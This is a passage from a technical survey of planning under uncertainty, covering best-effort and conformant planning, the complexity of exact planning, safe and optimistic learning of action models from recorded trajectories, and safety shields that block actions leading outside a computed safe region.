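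A designer can remove the need to assume fairness by limiting the number of attempts. After ten presses, for example, the robot could take the parcel back to the store and call a porter. This is a strong policy for a weaker goal, that the parcel ends up either in the office or back in the store with a porter on the way. The model must include a count of the presses so that the policy can specify a different action after the tenth.

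Aminof and colleagues assume neither a fair environment nor a hostile one. One policy strictly dominates another if it reaches the goal in every environment where the other does, and in at least one where the other does not. A *best-effort* policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. Such a policy always exists. The planner can build one by using a strong policy wherever there is one and a weak policy wherever the goal is only possible. At the unreliable door, the robot would still keep pressing the button, but with no guarantee that the door will open.

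A best effort may be good enough for a delivery, but a safety constraint must hold in every case. The planner can combine the two by forbidding each action in any state where it could have an unsafe outcome, then looking for a best-effort policy among the remaining actions.

### What exact planning costs

The amount of computation needed depends on how many situations the planner has to tell apart. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states. A belief state can be any non-empty set of these states, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 possible belief states. The hospital robot's 20 states give 1,048,575 belief states.

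| What the agent can observe | What the planner searches | Complexity of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state known, one outcome per action | States | PSPACE-complete |
| Several outcomes, full state visible | States | EXPTIME-complete |
| Nothing (conformant planning) | Belief states | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state (contingent planning) | Belief states | 2EXPTIME-complete |

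With full observation, the layer method gives an exponential upper bound on time. It makes at most 2ⁿ passes, because each pass except the last adds at least one state, and each pass examines at most 2ⁿ states. Aminof and colleagues cite Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) for the matching lower bound. Best-effort planning is in the same complexity class.

The halving method that Bylander used for classical planning also works on belief states in conformant planning. A shortest plan never repeats a belief state, so it has fewer than 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, and the halving goes about 2ⁿ levels deep. Storing one belief state takes 2ⁿ bits, one for each state. The method therefore needs exponential memory, which puts conformant planning in EXPSPACE. Haslum and Jonsson proved in 1999 that conformant planning is also as hard as any problem in that class.

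Contingent planning combines both difficulties. The planner can apply the layer method to belief states instead of states, but there are doubly exponentially many belief states, so the method takes doubly exponential time. Rintanen proved in the same 2004 paper that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to check a finished plan. In classical planning, checking takes one pass through the plan's states. If k facts are unknown at the start, a direct check of a conformant plan must repeat this pass for up to 2ᵏ initial states. Palacios and Geffner note that checking stays hard even for short plans.

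### An exact planner in practice

These are worst cases, and a planner can do much better when many states need the same action. Aminof and colleagues write problems so that goals and preconditions list only facts that must be true, never facts that must be false. Making more facts true therefore never makes a solvable state unsolvable, and their planner, FONDANT, relies on this property.

FONDANT stores only the smallest sets of facts that guarantee success. For example, the set "robot in the corridor, parcel on the tray, door open" covers every state in which these three facts hold. Each set comes with an action and a rank. The agent finds the sets that match its current state and takes the action of the set with the lowest rank. Every outcome of that action matches a set of lower rank, so the agent always gets closer to the goal.

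The hospital's safety constraint forbids a combination of facts, so it must be rewritten for this format. The positive fact "tray empty" can be a precondition for entering the laboratory and for staying there, and the robot must not pick up the parcel inside.

Aminof and colleagues compared FONDANT with two earlier planners, PR2 and FOND-SAT, on problems from eight domains. They gave each planner 30 minutes and 16 GiB of memory per problem. The table shows how many of the problems with a strong policy each planner solved.

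| Problems | FONDANT | PR2 | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle-tireworld (40) | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Zenotravel (15) | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| All eight domains (213) | 213 | 204 | 162 |

FONDANT took at most 12.2 seconds on any of the 213 problems it solved. On the 204 that PR2 also solved, FONDANT averaged 0.5 seconds and PR2 averaged 24.1, although PR2 was faster in six of the eight domains. FONDANT's preparation takes a fixed amount of time, which is a larger share of the total on easy problems.

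Another nine problems had no strong policy. FONDANT proved this in under four seconds for each problem. FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine. PR2 ran out of time on four, and on the other five it showed only that no strong policy exists up to a certain limit on the policy's structure.

### Planning with three truth values

FONDANT requires the agent to see the full state. When some facts stay hidden, a planner can save time by approximating belief states instead of tracking them exactly. In the *0-approximation*, each fact is true, false or unknown. An effect makes a fact true if all the effect's conditions are known to be true. A true fact stays true only if every effect that could make it false has a condition known to be false. The planner therefore never treats a fact as true when it might be false, so its plans are correct.

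In 2000, Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo compared exact planning with the 0-approximation for plans of polynomial length. Eiter and colleagues report that exact planning without sensing is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Σ₂ᴾ is a class above NP that includes questions of the form "is there a plan that works for all initial states?" Under the 0-approximation, the problem is only NP-complete. Checking a plan takes polynomial time because it involves following just one three-valued state.

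The exact problem becomes harder if plans can be longer. Eiter and colleagues found that it is NEXPTIME-complete in their planning language, K, which places it between EXPTIME and EXPSPACE. A request in K states how many steps the plan may take, which rules out the doubly exponential plans that conformant planning can otherwise require.

The 0-approximation also works for contingent plans. According to *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*, deciding whether a contingent plan of limited size exists is NP-complete under this approximation. However, planning with it is incomplete, since for some problems it misses a plan that exists.

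*h-approximation* (2013) recovers some of the lost plans with little extra computation. It records what the agent knows about earlier moments, so the agent can draw conclusions about the past. For example, a robot that tries to drive through a doorway and then finds itself in the next room can infer that the door was open. Deciding whether a plan exists is still in NP.

### The bomb in the toilet

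A standard puzzle shows the weakness of three truth values. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in the toilet defuses any bomb inside it. The agent cannot look inside the packages, but it can dunk both.

Palacios and Geffner solve such problems by translating them into classical ones, which they hand to an ordinary planner. Their simplest translation, K₀, replaces each fact L with two new facts. KL means that L is known to be true, and K¬L means that L is known to be false. An effect "if C, then L" becomes two rules:

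- If C is known to be true, L becomes known to be true.
- If C is not known to be false, L is no longer known to be false.

Let in₁ and in₂ mean that the bomb is in package 1 or package 2. Dunking package 1 has the effect "if in₁, then defused". At the start, neither in₁ nor in₂ is known to be true, so the first rule never applies. The second rule applies, so after the first dunk the agent no longer knows that the bomb is live. But it never learns that the bomb is defused, however many packages it dunks. K₀ cannot combine "one of the packages contains the bomb" with "I have dunked both", so the classical planner finds no plan.

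K₀ is thus a conservative check, like Weld and Etzioni's violation function when the planner has not yet chosen which file to delete. Its failure here depends on how the problem is written. If the model included the fact "package 1 is harmless", which dunking makes true whatever the package contains, K₀ would find the plan immediately.

The fuller translation adds *tags*, which are assumptions about the initial state. KL/t means "if t was true at the start, L is true now". For the bomb, the tags are in₁ and in₂. The translation also adds a *merge* action. If L holds under each of several tags, and at least one of those tags must have been true at the start, the merge makes L known without any assumption.

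| After | If the bomb is in package 1 | If the bomb is in package 2 | Without an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Live | Live | Live |
| Dunking package 1 | Defused | Live | Unknown |
| Dunking package 2 | Defused | Defused | Unknown |
| Merge | Defused | Defused | Defused |

The classical planner returns "dunk 1, dunk 2, merge". The merge is only a reasoning step, so the agent skips it and carries out the two dunks. Palacios and Geffner prove that the resulting plans are correct as long as every tag is possible and every merge covers all the cases. If a safety constraint is added as a precondition, the agent may take an action only when it knows the result is safe. Merges can establish these preconditions as well as goals.

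### Width and the price of more cases

Using one tag for every possible initial state makes the translation complete, but it quickly becomes too large. In Palacios and Geffner's version of the puzzle, any number of packages may contain bombs, so 20 packages give about a million initial states. With one tag per state, the planner took 5.9 seconds for 10 packages and ran out of memory for 20.

Far fewer tags are often enough. Suppose a lamp is connected to 20 switches, at least one of which works, and nobody knows which. There are 1,048,575 possible initial states. If a plan turns the lamp on when only switch 7 works, it also does so when switches 7 and 12 both work. The planner therefore needs to consider only the 20 states in which exactly one switch works, because a plan that succeeds in all of those succeeds in every other state too.

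Palacios and Geffner's *conformant width* measures how many uncertainties must be considered together. For each goal and precondition, they collect the uncertain statements about the initial state that can affect it, such as "the bomb is in package 1 or package 2". They then find the smallest number of these statements whose combined cases settle everything relevant to that goal or precondition. The width is the largest of these numbers. The bomb puzzle has width 1 however many packages there are, because whether package 7 is harmless has nothing to do with package 8.

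The translation Kᵢ combines up to i statements. It is always correct, and it is complete for problems whose width is at most i. If each statement has m alternatives, combining i of them gives up to mⁱ cases, so the size of the translation grows exponentially with i, but for a fixed i it is polynomial in the size of the problem.

Most of the benchmark problems that Palacios and Geffner examined have width 1, except those in which many unknown facts interact. If a robot must collect several objects from unknown locations and can hold only one at a time, each object's location affects whether the robot's hand is free, so the width equals the number of objects. On a four-by-four grid, their planner, T₀, took 0.3 seconds to find a plan for collecting one object and 35 seconds for two, but ran out of memory with three.

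T₀ first tries K₁, which is fast but may miss plans. If that fails, it uses a complete translation, which may be exponentially large. T₀ won the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. For 100 packages and one toilet, it took half a second to find a plan that dunks each package once and flushes between dunks. Conformant-FF, a planner that searches belief states directly, took 56.7 seconds. Belief-state search did better on the task of finding the centre of a grid. KACMBP, another belief-state planner, solved the 96-by-96 and 100-by-100 grids in 0.3 seconds, while T₀ took 50 seconds on the first and ran out of memory on the second.

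A planner that used only K₁ would sometimes report that a solvable problem has no plan. One benchmark is to design a sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps that sorts any list of a given length. This is a conformant plan because the steps have to work without anyone looking at the list. The usual encoding describes each entry separately, and K₁ turns it into a classical problem that has no solution. The classical planner correctly reports this, even though sorting networks exist. When Palacios and Geffner rewrote the problem with facts about which of two entries is smaller, even K₀ was enough, and they could solve it for lists of up to 20 entries.

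## Cautious and optimistic models learned from observed behaviour

The planners described so far all start from an action model that a person wrote. Writing these models is slow and error-prone, so researchers have developed programs that learn them from records of an agent's behaviour. These records always leave gaps. If a robot has only driven down a corridor with the lights on, nobody can tell from its records whether it needs the lights.

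When records of observed behaviour don't settle whether an action will work, a program can learn either a cautious or an optimistic model. A cautious model allows an action only where the records prove that it works, so the planner's plans are correct, but it misses any plan that relies on something unproven. An optimistic model allows an action wherever the records do not rule it out, so the planner misses no working plan, but some of its plans fail.

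In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) chose a cautious approach because they wanted a planner for agents whose actions must never fail. One example is tiny robots that deliver drugs inside the body, which would probably be unable to replan after a failure. Such agents can't learn by trial and error, so the method uses only records of successful runs, such as those made while a person controlled the agent.

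### What the records prove

A *trajectory* is the record of one run, listing states and actions alternately from the first state to the end. Stern and Juba split each trajectory into steps of the form (s, a, s′), where s and s′ are the states before and after action a. Each state gives the value of every variable, such as "truck at A". They assume that the records are complete and accurate, that each action has one outcome, and that preconditions are lists of required values, with no "or".

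Let pre(a) and eff(a) be the true preconditions and effects of action a, which the program has to work out. Each step provides three pieces of evidence:

- A value that is missing from s cannot be a precondition, because the action worked without it.
- A value that is missing from s′ cannot be an effect.
- A value that is in s′ but not in s must be an effect, because nothing else changes the state.

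Over all the recorded steps that use a, this gives

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′.

The symbol ⋂ denotes the values that appear in every step, ⋃ the values that appear in at least one, and s′ \ s the values in s′ that are not in s. The lower bound on the preconditions is the empty set ∅, because a value that was present in every step may have been there by coincidence.

The cautious model gives each action the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects. It leaves out any action that never appears in the records. Any classical planner can use the model.

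Stern and Juba's example has one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C. In the first trajectory, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package there, drives to C and unloads it. The package was at B when the truck left A, so the program must treat "package at B" as a possible precondition for driving from A to B. In a second trajectory, the truck drives from A to B and on to C while the package stays at A.

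| Trajectories | States before the drive from A to B | Learned preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| First only | Truck at A, package at B | Truck at A, package at B |
| Both | Truck at A, package at B; truck at A, package at A | Truck at A |

With only the first trajectory, the planner cannot send the truck from A to B if the package is at C, although the real truck could make the trip. The second trajectory removes the unnecessary precondition. It also corrects the drive from B to C, for which the program had required the package to be on the truck. But neither trajectory shows the truck picking up a package at A, so the model still lacks that action. With no trajectories, the model would have no actions, and the planner would return no plan for any request that required one.

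### Why plans from the cautious model work

Stern and Juba call a learned model *safe* if, whenever it allows an action, the real agent can take that action and the result is exactly the state the model predicts. The proof that the cautious model is safe has two steps.

If the cautious model allows action a in state s, then s contains every value that was present each time a was recorded. The true preconditions are among those values, so the real agent can take a in s.

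A real effect missing from the cautious model does not make its predictions wrong. Suppose an action sets a variable x to the value v, but the model does not list this effect. Then the action never changed x to v in the records. Since x always equalled v afterwards, it must also have equalled v before, so the cautious model includes "x = v" as a precondition. In any state where the model allows the action, x already equals v, and the model correctly predicts that it stays the same.

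The first step fails if a real precondition contains an "or". Suppose the robot can pass a door if the door is unlocked or the robot carries a badge. The records show it passing once without a badge when the door was unlocked, and once with a badge when the door was locked. Neither condition holds in both records, so the program drops both. The planner may then send the robot to the locked door without a badge.

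*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes a remedy that treats "unlocked or has a badge" as a single condition. The program keeps this condition because it holds in both records. The program has to consider every such combination of up to k facts, and the number of trajectories it needs grows steeply with k.

### How many trajectories are enough

No finite number of trajectories can guarantee that the program learns the exact model, because some action may never appear. Stern and Juba therefore ask how many trajectories the planner needs to solve most problems. They assume that the training runs and the new problems come from the same probability distribution, which can be any distribution at all. Their answer is that it is enough to have

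m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

trajectories. Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables, and d is the largest number of values that any variable can have. The planner may miss a solvable problem with probability at most ε. The training records may be so unrepresentative that this promise fails, but the probability of that is at most δ.

The formula gives about 11,000 trajectories for a robot with 20 actions and 30 yes-or-no variables when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Reducing δ to 0.005 adds only about 900, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies the number by ten.

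The proof considers two reasons why the planner might miss a plan. One is that the plan needs an action that never appears in the m observed trajectories. An action is rare if it appears in a random trajectory with probability below ε/(2|A|). Together, rare actions appear in at most a fraction ε/2 of trajectories, so the planner can do without them. Any other action is missing from all m observed trajectories with probability at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))ᵐ, which the formula makes small enough.

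The other reason is that the learned preconditions are still too strict. Suppose an assignment of preconditions to actions would block at least a fraction ε/2 of trajectories. The program can learn it only if the training set contains none of those trajectories, which has probability at most (1 − ε/2)ᵐ. Stern and Juba multiply this bound by the number of possible assignments, which they give as d to the power of |X| · |A|, and choose m so that the product is at most δ/2.

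Their count is slightly too low because a precondition can also leave a variable out, which gives each variable d + 1 options instead of d. With this correction, the robot in the example needs about 13,300 trajectories instead of 11,000. Juba and colleagues count the extra option in their later paper.

The guarantee is called *probably approximately complete*, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Correctness needs neither qualifier, because every plan works if the assumptions about the records and the actions hold, however few trajectories the program was given.

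The completeness guarantee covers only problems like those in training. If staff start sending the robot to a new wing, the planner may find no plan for most of those requests. And if the training runs came from a planner that left hard problems unsolved, the new planner is only guaranteed to solve most of what the old one could.

Even a small ε can make refusals unreliable. Suppose that 90 out of 100 requests have a solution and the planner misses a tenth of those. It then refuses the ten requests that have no solution and nine that do, so nearly half of its refusals are wrong. Stern and Juba use Bayes' rule to choose ε for a given limit on wrong refusals. In this example, limiting them to 5% of all refusals would require an ε of about 0.006, and the formula would then require about 188,000 trajectories.

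### A second model to interpret refusals

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) describes a program that learns both a cautious and an optimistic model. The paper compares models by their transitions, the steps (s, a, s′) that each model allows. The cautious model is a *sound action model*, which allows only transitions that the real system also has. The optimistic model is a *complete action model*, which allows every transition that the real system has, and perhaps others.

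Any plan that works in the sound model also works in reality, and any plan that works in reality also works in the complete model. An agent with both models can therefore be in one of three situations:

| Sound model | Complete model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Has a plan | Has a plan | The sound model's plan will work |
| Has no plan | Has a plan | A plan may or may not exist |
| Has no plan | Has no plan | No plan exists |

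With only a cautious model, the agent could not tell a problem for which only the complete model yields a plan from one for which neither model does. In the first case, it may be worth trying the complete model's plan if a failure would do little damage, or asking for more training records if it would do a lot.

The program, VSLAM, builds on *version spaces*, a learning method that Tom Mitchell published in 1982. A version space is the set of all hypotheses consistent with the data. The program needs to store only the most cautious and most optimistic hypotheses, because every hypothesis between them is also consistent.

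Suppose the robot is learning when it can use a lift. This might depend on whether the power is on and whether the lift is empty. The example follows one that Aineto and Scala work through with abstract symbols.

| New record | Most cautious precondition | Most optimistic precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the power on and the lift empty | Power on and lift empty | None |
| Failure with the power off and the lift occupied | Power on and lift empty | Power on or lift empty |
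| Success with the power on and the lift occupied | Power on | Power on |

After the third record, only one hypothesis remains, which shows that the program has found the true precondition. Stern and Juba's program cannot detect this because it keeps no optimistic hypotheses to compare with the cautious one.

The second row shows why a complete model needs preconditions with "or". After the failure, the real precondition could be "power on", "lift empty" or both. A complete model must allow the action wherever any of these would allow it. A list of required facts cannot express this. The list "power on" would wrongly exclude the case where the lift only needs to be empty, and an empty list would allow the action even in the state where it just failed.

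Complete models also need nondeterministic effects. Suppose a warning lamp was off before and after every recorded use of the lift. Using the lift may switch the lamp off or have no effect on it. The cautious model allows the lift only when the lamp is already off, where both possibilities give the same result. The complete model must also cover the case where the lamp is on, so it has to allow both outcomes. If k possible effects are uncertain in this way, the model contains 2ᵏ combinations of effects.

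Aineto and Scala prove that no better models are possible with the same records. Their sound model contains exactly the transitions that all consistent models share. If the program added another, at least one consistent model would lack it, and that model might be the true one. Their complete model contains every transition that appears in at least one consistent model, so removing any of them would be just as risky. (An earlier version of the paper has a definition that ranks larger complete models as better. This must be a misprint, since a model that allowed everything would then come first. The conference version has it the right way round.)

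As records accumulate, the two models eventually converge on the true model, but the optimistic preconditions only become stricter when the records include a failed action. If every recorded action succeeded, the optimistic model still allows every action in every state, and a planner can hardly ever use it to prove that a problem has no solution. Agents for which failure is dangerous are unlikely to have many records of failures, unless someone can collect them in a simulator.

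Failures can also expose a wrong assumption. Suppose the robot in the door-and-badge example tries the locked door without a badge and fails. No plain list of required facts now fits all three records, so the version space is empty. VSLAM detects this, and its user learns that either the records contain errors or the true precondition has a form the program cannot express.

### A comparison on four domains

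Aineto and Scala tested the two models on four sets of problems from the International Planning Competition: stacking blocks, driving delivery lorries (Driverlog), running a lift (Miconic) and scheduling satellites. They generated 20 random problems for each set and solved them with an existing planner. The steps of these plans were the positive examples. The negative examples were randomly chosen actions that were impossible in the states the plans passed through. They gave the actions extra parameters to slow learning, because with the original versions almost nothing was left to learn after two problems.

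Aineto and Scala used half of the examples for training and half for testing, and scored each model by how well it separated possible steps from impossible ones. *Precision* is the share of the steps a model allows that are possible, and *recall* is the share of the possible steps that it allows. A sound model always has perfect precision, and a complete model always has perfect recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a sound model that allows half of the possible steps scores 0.67.

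The complete model usually performed better early in training, and the sound model did later. The sound model did better on the blocks problems, which had about 13 negative examples for each positive one. The complete model did well on the lift and satellite problems, which had fewer than three. Aineto and Scala explain that problems with a high share of impossible actions have strict preconditions, which are closer to the cautious hypothesis.

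The comparison also included FAMA, a program that returns a single model consistent with the records but does not guarantee that the model is sound or complete. FAMA had the best scores on the blocks problems. On the lift problems, its score rose and fell as the number of examples grew, whereas the other two models only improved. It ran out of memory on the remaining two sets of problems.

The F1 score gives equal weight to precision and recall. This makes sense for measuring how much each model has learned, but an agent that must not fail needs a model with perfect precision, whatever the model's F1 score. For such an agent, the complete model is useful mainly for showing that no plan exists.

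### Learning one rule for many objects

Stern and Juba's program treats "drive from A to B" and "drive from B to C" as unrelated actions, so it has to observe each one separately. Juba and colleagues extended the method to actions with parameters, such as "drive truck t from place x to place y". Their algorithm, SAM (Safe Action Model) learning, can use one observed trip to learn about all such trips.

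SAM also assumes that an action's preconditions and effects involve only the objects named in the action. "Drive t from x to y" does not mention the package, so the package's position never becomes a candidate precondition, whereas the program in the earlier example needed a second trajectory to rule it out.

The number of trajectories SAM needs does not depend on the number of objects. For a domain with trucks and packages, two kinds of fact and three kinds of action, Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 trajectories are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. Stern and Juba's formula gives about 7,300 for one truck, one package and three places, and the number rises with each added place.

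In practice, SAM needed far fewer trajectories than the theoretical bounds require. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 competition domains, and it found the exact model from a single trajectory in 11 of them and from two trajectories in the other. One trajectory can contain many steps, and the benchmarks have only a few kinds of action. The bounds have to hold for any distribution of problems, including ones in which an important action hardly ever appears.

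The proof that SAM is safe assumes that each parameter of an action stands for a different object. Suppose an action has two parameters, x and y, and every record of it uses the same room as both x and y. If the room ends up locked, the records do not show whether the action locks x, y or both. An extended version of SAM handles such cases by allowing the action only where its effects are certain. It is still safe, but the model it produces is exponentially large in the worst case.

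Juba and colleagues expect that the method could be adapted to random errors in the records if the error rate is known or is the same for all facts, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. They believe that no method can learn a safe model if the environment is also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts. They expected similar guarantees to be possible for some cases in which part of the state is hidden, and Le, Juba and Stern published an extension to partial observability in 2024.

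### Numbers and the price of caution

Many actions depend on quantities such as battery charge. The N-SAM algorithm extends the cautious approach to these actions. If the robot has climbed a ramp with its battery at 40% and at 90%, N-SAM allows the climb at any charge in between. This is safe if the true preconditions are linear inequalities, because a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds everywhere between them. With several quantities, N-SAM allows the action anywhere in the *convex hull* of the recorded values, the smallest region that contains them all and the straight line between any two of its points.

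According to *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023), N-SAM works well on standard benchmarks, but the number of records it needs can grow very quickly in the worst case. N-SAM also does not use an action until it has enough independent observations of that action, at least one more than the number of quantities that may matter. An improved version, N-SAM*, can use an action after a single observation and is still safe.

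*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) proves that failures cannot improve a cautious model's numeric preconditions. If the robot fails to climb the ramp at 5%, the true limit could still be anywhere between 5% and 40%, so the planner cannot rely on 39%. Failures help an optimistic model, however, because its boundary lies somewhere between the failures and the successes.

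Their program, NOAM, learns both models while the agent works. For each new problem, it first looks for a plan with the cautious model. If it finds none, it tries the optimistic model, and if that also fails, the agent explores by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM on nine domains, with 80 training problems in each. The table shows how each model then performed on new problems in five of those domains.

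| Domain | Possible actions that the cautious model allowed | Problems solved, cautious | Problems solved, optimistic | Problems where the optimistic plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog | 52% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Rovers | 68% | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| Satellite | 7% | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sailing | 73% | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Pogo (crafting in Minecraft) | 36% | 81% | 24% | 76% |

Impossible actions never caused a plan from the cautious model to fail. The cautious model solved more problems than the optimistic model in four of the nine domains and as many or fewer in the other five.

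In Pogo, the optimistic model's precision on the test steps rounded to 1.00, yet its plans failed on most problems. A plan fails if any of its steps fails, so a single error in a model can cause every plan that uses the affected action to fail. A planner may also favour those plans if the error makes them look like a shorter way to reach the goal.

With the cautious model, the planner ran out of time on every Driverlog problem it failed to solve, rather than reporting that no plan exists. It also ran out of time on 61% of the Satellite problems. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the cautious models' complicated conditions slow the planner down. So even when the cautious model allows a plan, the planner may not find it in time.

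In another crafting domain, NOAM learned the wrong effect for an action. Crafting sticks adds four to the agent's supply, but in training the agent never had any sticks when it crafted them, so NOAM learned that crafting sets the number of sticks to four. The cautious model still predicted correctly because it also required the agent to have no sticks beforehand. The optimistic model dropped that precondition and predicted the wrong number whenever the agent already had some.

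NOAM guarantees only the plans made with the cautious model. The agent may try actions that fail while exploring or following optimistic plans. Mordoch and colleagues assume that a failed action leaves the state unchanged. This is reasonable for a crafting command that a game rejects, but a robot that fails to lift a tray may drop it. NOAM therefore suits simulators and tasks where failures are harmless, whereas Stern and Juba's nanobots would have to learn only from existing records.

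### Actions with random outcomes

The cautious approach also extends to actions with random outcomes. The SAM+ algorithm learns preconditions as before, by keeping whatever was true every time the action was taken. Effects are harder to learn. Juba and Stern (2022) point out in *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* that if a fact was already true before an action, the records do not show whether the action would have made it true.

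Earlier work assumed that an action's random effects on different facts are independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, if a robot stumbles, its parcel may fall and its alarm may go off together. A model with independent effects would also predict many cases where the parcel falls without the alarm going off.

Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, drop this assumption. They instead require each action to have only a few possible sets of effects, though each set may change any number of facts. The robot's two sets might be "nothing happens" and "the parcel falls and the alarm goes off". If the number of sets has a fixed limit, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs a polynomial number of records.

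Their algorithm keeps modified forms of both guarantees. It allows an action only in states where the model accurately describes what may happen, and with high probability the learned model contains plans for goals like those in training. But accuracy here refers to probabilities, so a plan that fails one time in ten can be consistent with a perfectly accurate model. If every outcome has to be acceptable, the planner still needs a strong policy.

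### Executing as predicted and avoiding harm

In all this work, "safe" means that actions can be carried out and have the predicted results, not that they are harmless. Suppose a porter steers the hospital robot through the laboratory with a parcel on its tray, and the program learns from the record. The cautious model then allows that trip and correctly predicts that the robot will be in the laboratory with the parcel. The resulting plan is safe in Stern and Juba's sense but breaks the hospital's safety constraint.

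A planner can prevent this by discarding any action that leads to an unsafe state, as forward search did in the first example. The cautious model suits this test because it exactly predicts the result of any action it allows. Using a learned model does not weaken the safety constraint, as long as someone has written the constraint down and the recorded variables are enough to recognise an unsafe state.

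Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that people are more likely to write incomplete goals when they use learned models. When people write a model by hand, they usually write the goal along with it, and they have to think about the part of the world that the model describes. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may never have done this. Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which a goal can then leave out something that its author cares about:

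- The author does not think of a side effect, such as the robot knocking over a vase.
- The author misunderstands what a fact in the model refers to, such as how little an object must be to count as "small".
- The author does not know that the model contains a relevant fact.
- The model has no fact for the side effect at all.
- The model wrongly implies that the side effect is impossible, so the author does not forbid it.
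- The author expects the planner to use common sense, as another person would.

A cautious model helps only with the wrong prediction, and only for facts that the records contain. The other problems concern what people know and what the model can express, and neither more training records nor a proof that the model is sound would help with them.

Klassen and colleagues argue their case without experiments on learned models, and they also see an advantage in learning. A hand-written model often describes only what matters for the task, while a learned one may also describe other objects, such as a vase. A planner could then notice that a plan breaks the vase and look for one that changes less, or one that leaves other agents able to reach their goals. This works only if the learning program records more effects than the task requires. They also suggest monitoring for side effects while the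 agent carries out a plan.

A cautious model can protect against some harms that nobody listed. Suppose staff only ever drove the robot down the corridor when it was empty, and the records include this fact. "Corridor empty" then becomes a learned precondition for driving there, although the robot's motors would work just as well in a crowd. But this protection is accidental, and it disappears as soon as one record shows the robot driving past a patient. The planner can then find more plans, including some that send the robot through a crowded corridor.

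## Filters that block actions leading to unsafe states

A planner can test a whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. But many agents, such as neural networks that have learned by trial and error, pick one action at a time, so nobody can inspect their later actions in advance. A *safety filter*, or *shield*, checks each action such an agent proposes and blocks or replaces it if it could break the safety constraint.

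The simplest filter blocks an action if one of its possible outcomes is an unsafe state. This is not enough, because an agent can enter a state that is not yet a failure but from which failure is certain.

### The safe region

Suppose the hospital robot is at the top of a wet ramp (s₀) and has to reach the office beyond the foot of the ramp. It can turn left into a parking bay (s₁), or turn right and drive down. If it drives down, it either arrives at the foot (s₂) or starts to slide towards a staircase (s₃). The only unsafe state is falling down the stairs.

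| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Left | s₁ |
| s₀ | Right | s₂ or s₃ |
| s₁ | Wait | s₁ |
| s₂ | Drive on | Goal |
| s₃ | Brake | Fall |
| Goal | Wait | Goal |

A filter that looks one step ahead permits "right", because neither s₂ nor s₃ is a fall. If the robot then starts to slide, the filter can block "brake", but the robot has no other action and falls anyway.

The *safe region* is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. To compute it, let X₀ be the set of all states outside the unsafe set U. Each further set, Xᵢ₊₁, contains

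every state s in Xᵢ that has an action a with γ(s, a) ⊆ Xᵢ.

A state stays in the set only if some action keeps the agent in the set whatever the outcome. In the example, X₀ contains every state except the fall. The first round removes s₃, because braking leads to a fall. The second round removes nothing, because s₀ still has "left". The computation therefore ends with s₀, s₁, s₂ and the goal. The filter permits an action only if all its outcomes lie in this region, so it blocks "right". The robot ends up in the parking bay, where it is safe but has no route to the office.

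A set that a further round leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*, and the safe region is the greatest fixed point, meaning that it contains all the others. To see why, let Y be any set of states outside U in which every state has an action that keeps the agent in Y. A round can remove a state of Y only if an earlier round has removed another, so no state of Y is ever removed. If the i-th round removes a state, then bad luck can cause a failure within i steps of that state, whatever the agent does. The safe region therefore contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe.

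By contrast, the method for strong policies started with the goal and added states. An agent has to reach a goal in finitely many steps, but it can satisfy a safety constraint by, for example, waiting in a parking bay forever.

### Blocking only what safety requires

A filter can be correct but useless. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that a shield could replace every action with one from a policy already known to be safe. This would prevent all failures, but the agent would no longer decide anything. The opposite extreme is a shield that never interferes and so prevents no failures. These two shields correspond to the two trivial planners.

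For filters, the counterpart of completeness is *maximal permissiveness*. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a maximally permissive strategy as one that allows every course of events that any other safe strategy allows. Such a strategy blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

The filter built from the safe region has this property. If a policy avoids failure whatever the outcomes of its actions, the states it can lead to form a set like Y above. These states all lie in the safe region, so the filter permits every action the policy takes. A complete planner that uses only permitted actions will therefore find a safe policy that reaches the goal, if one exists. No such policy exists at the wet ramp, because every route to the office risks a slide.

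The filter does not make the agent choose well among the permitted actions. If the ramp were dry and "right" always led to s₂, the filter would permit both actions, and an agent that chose "left" would get stuck in the bay. The shields in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also protect goals. They allow only actions after which some strategy can still guarantee the whole specification, so such a shield would block "left" on the dry ramp.

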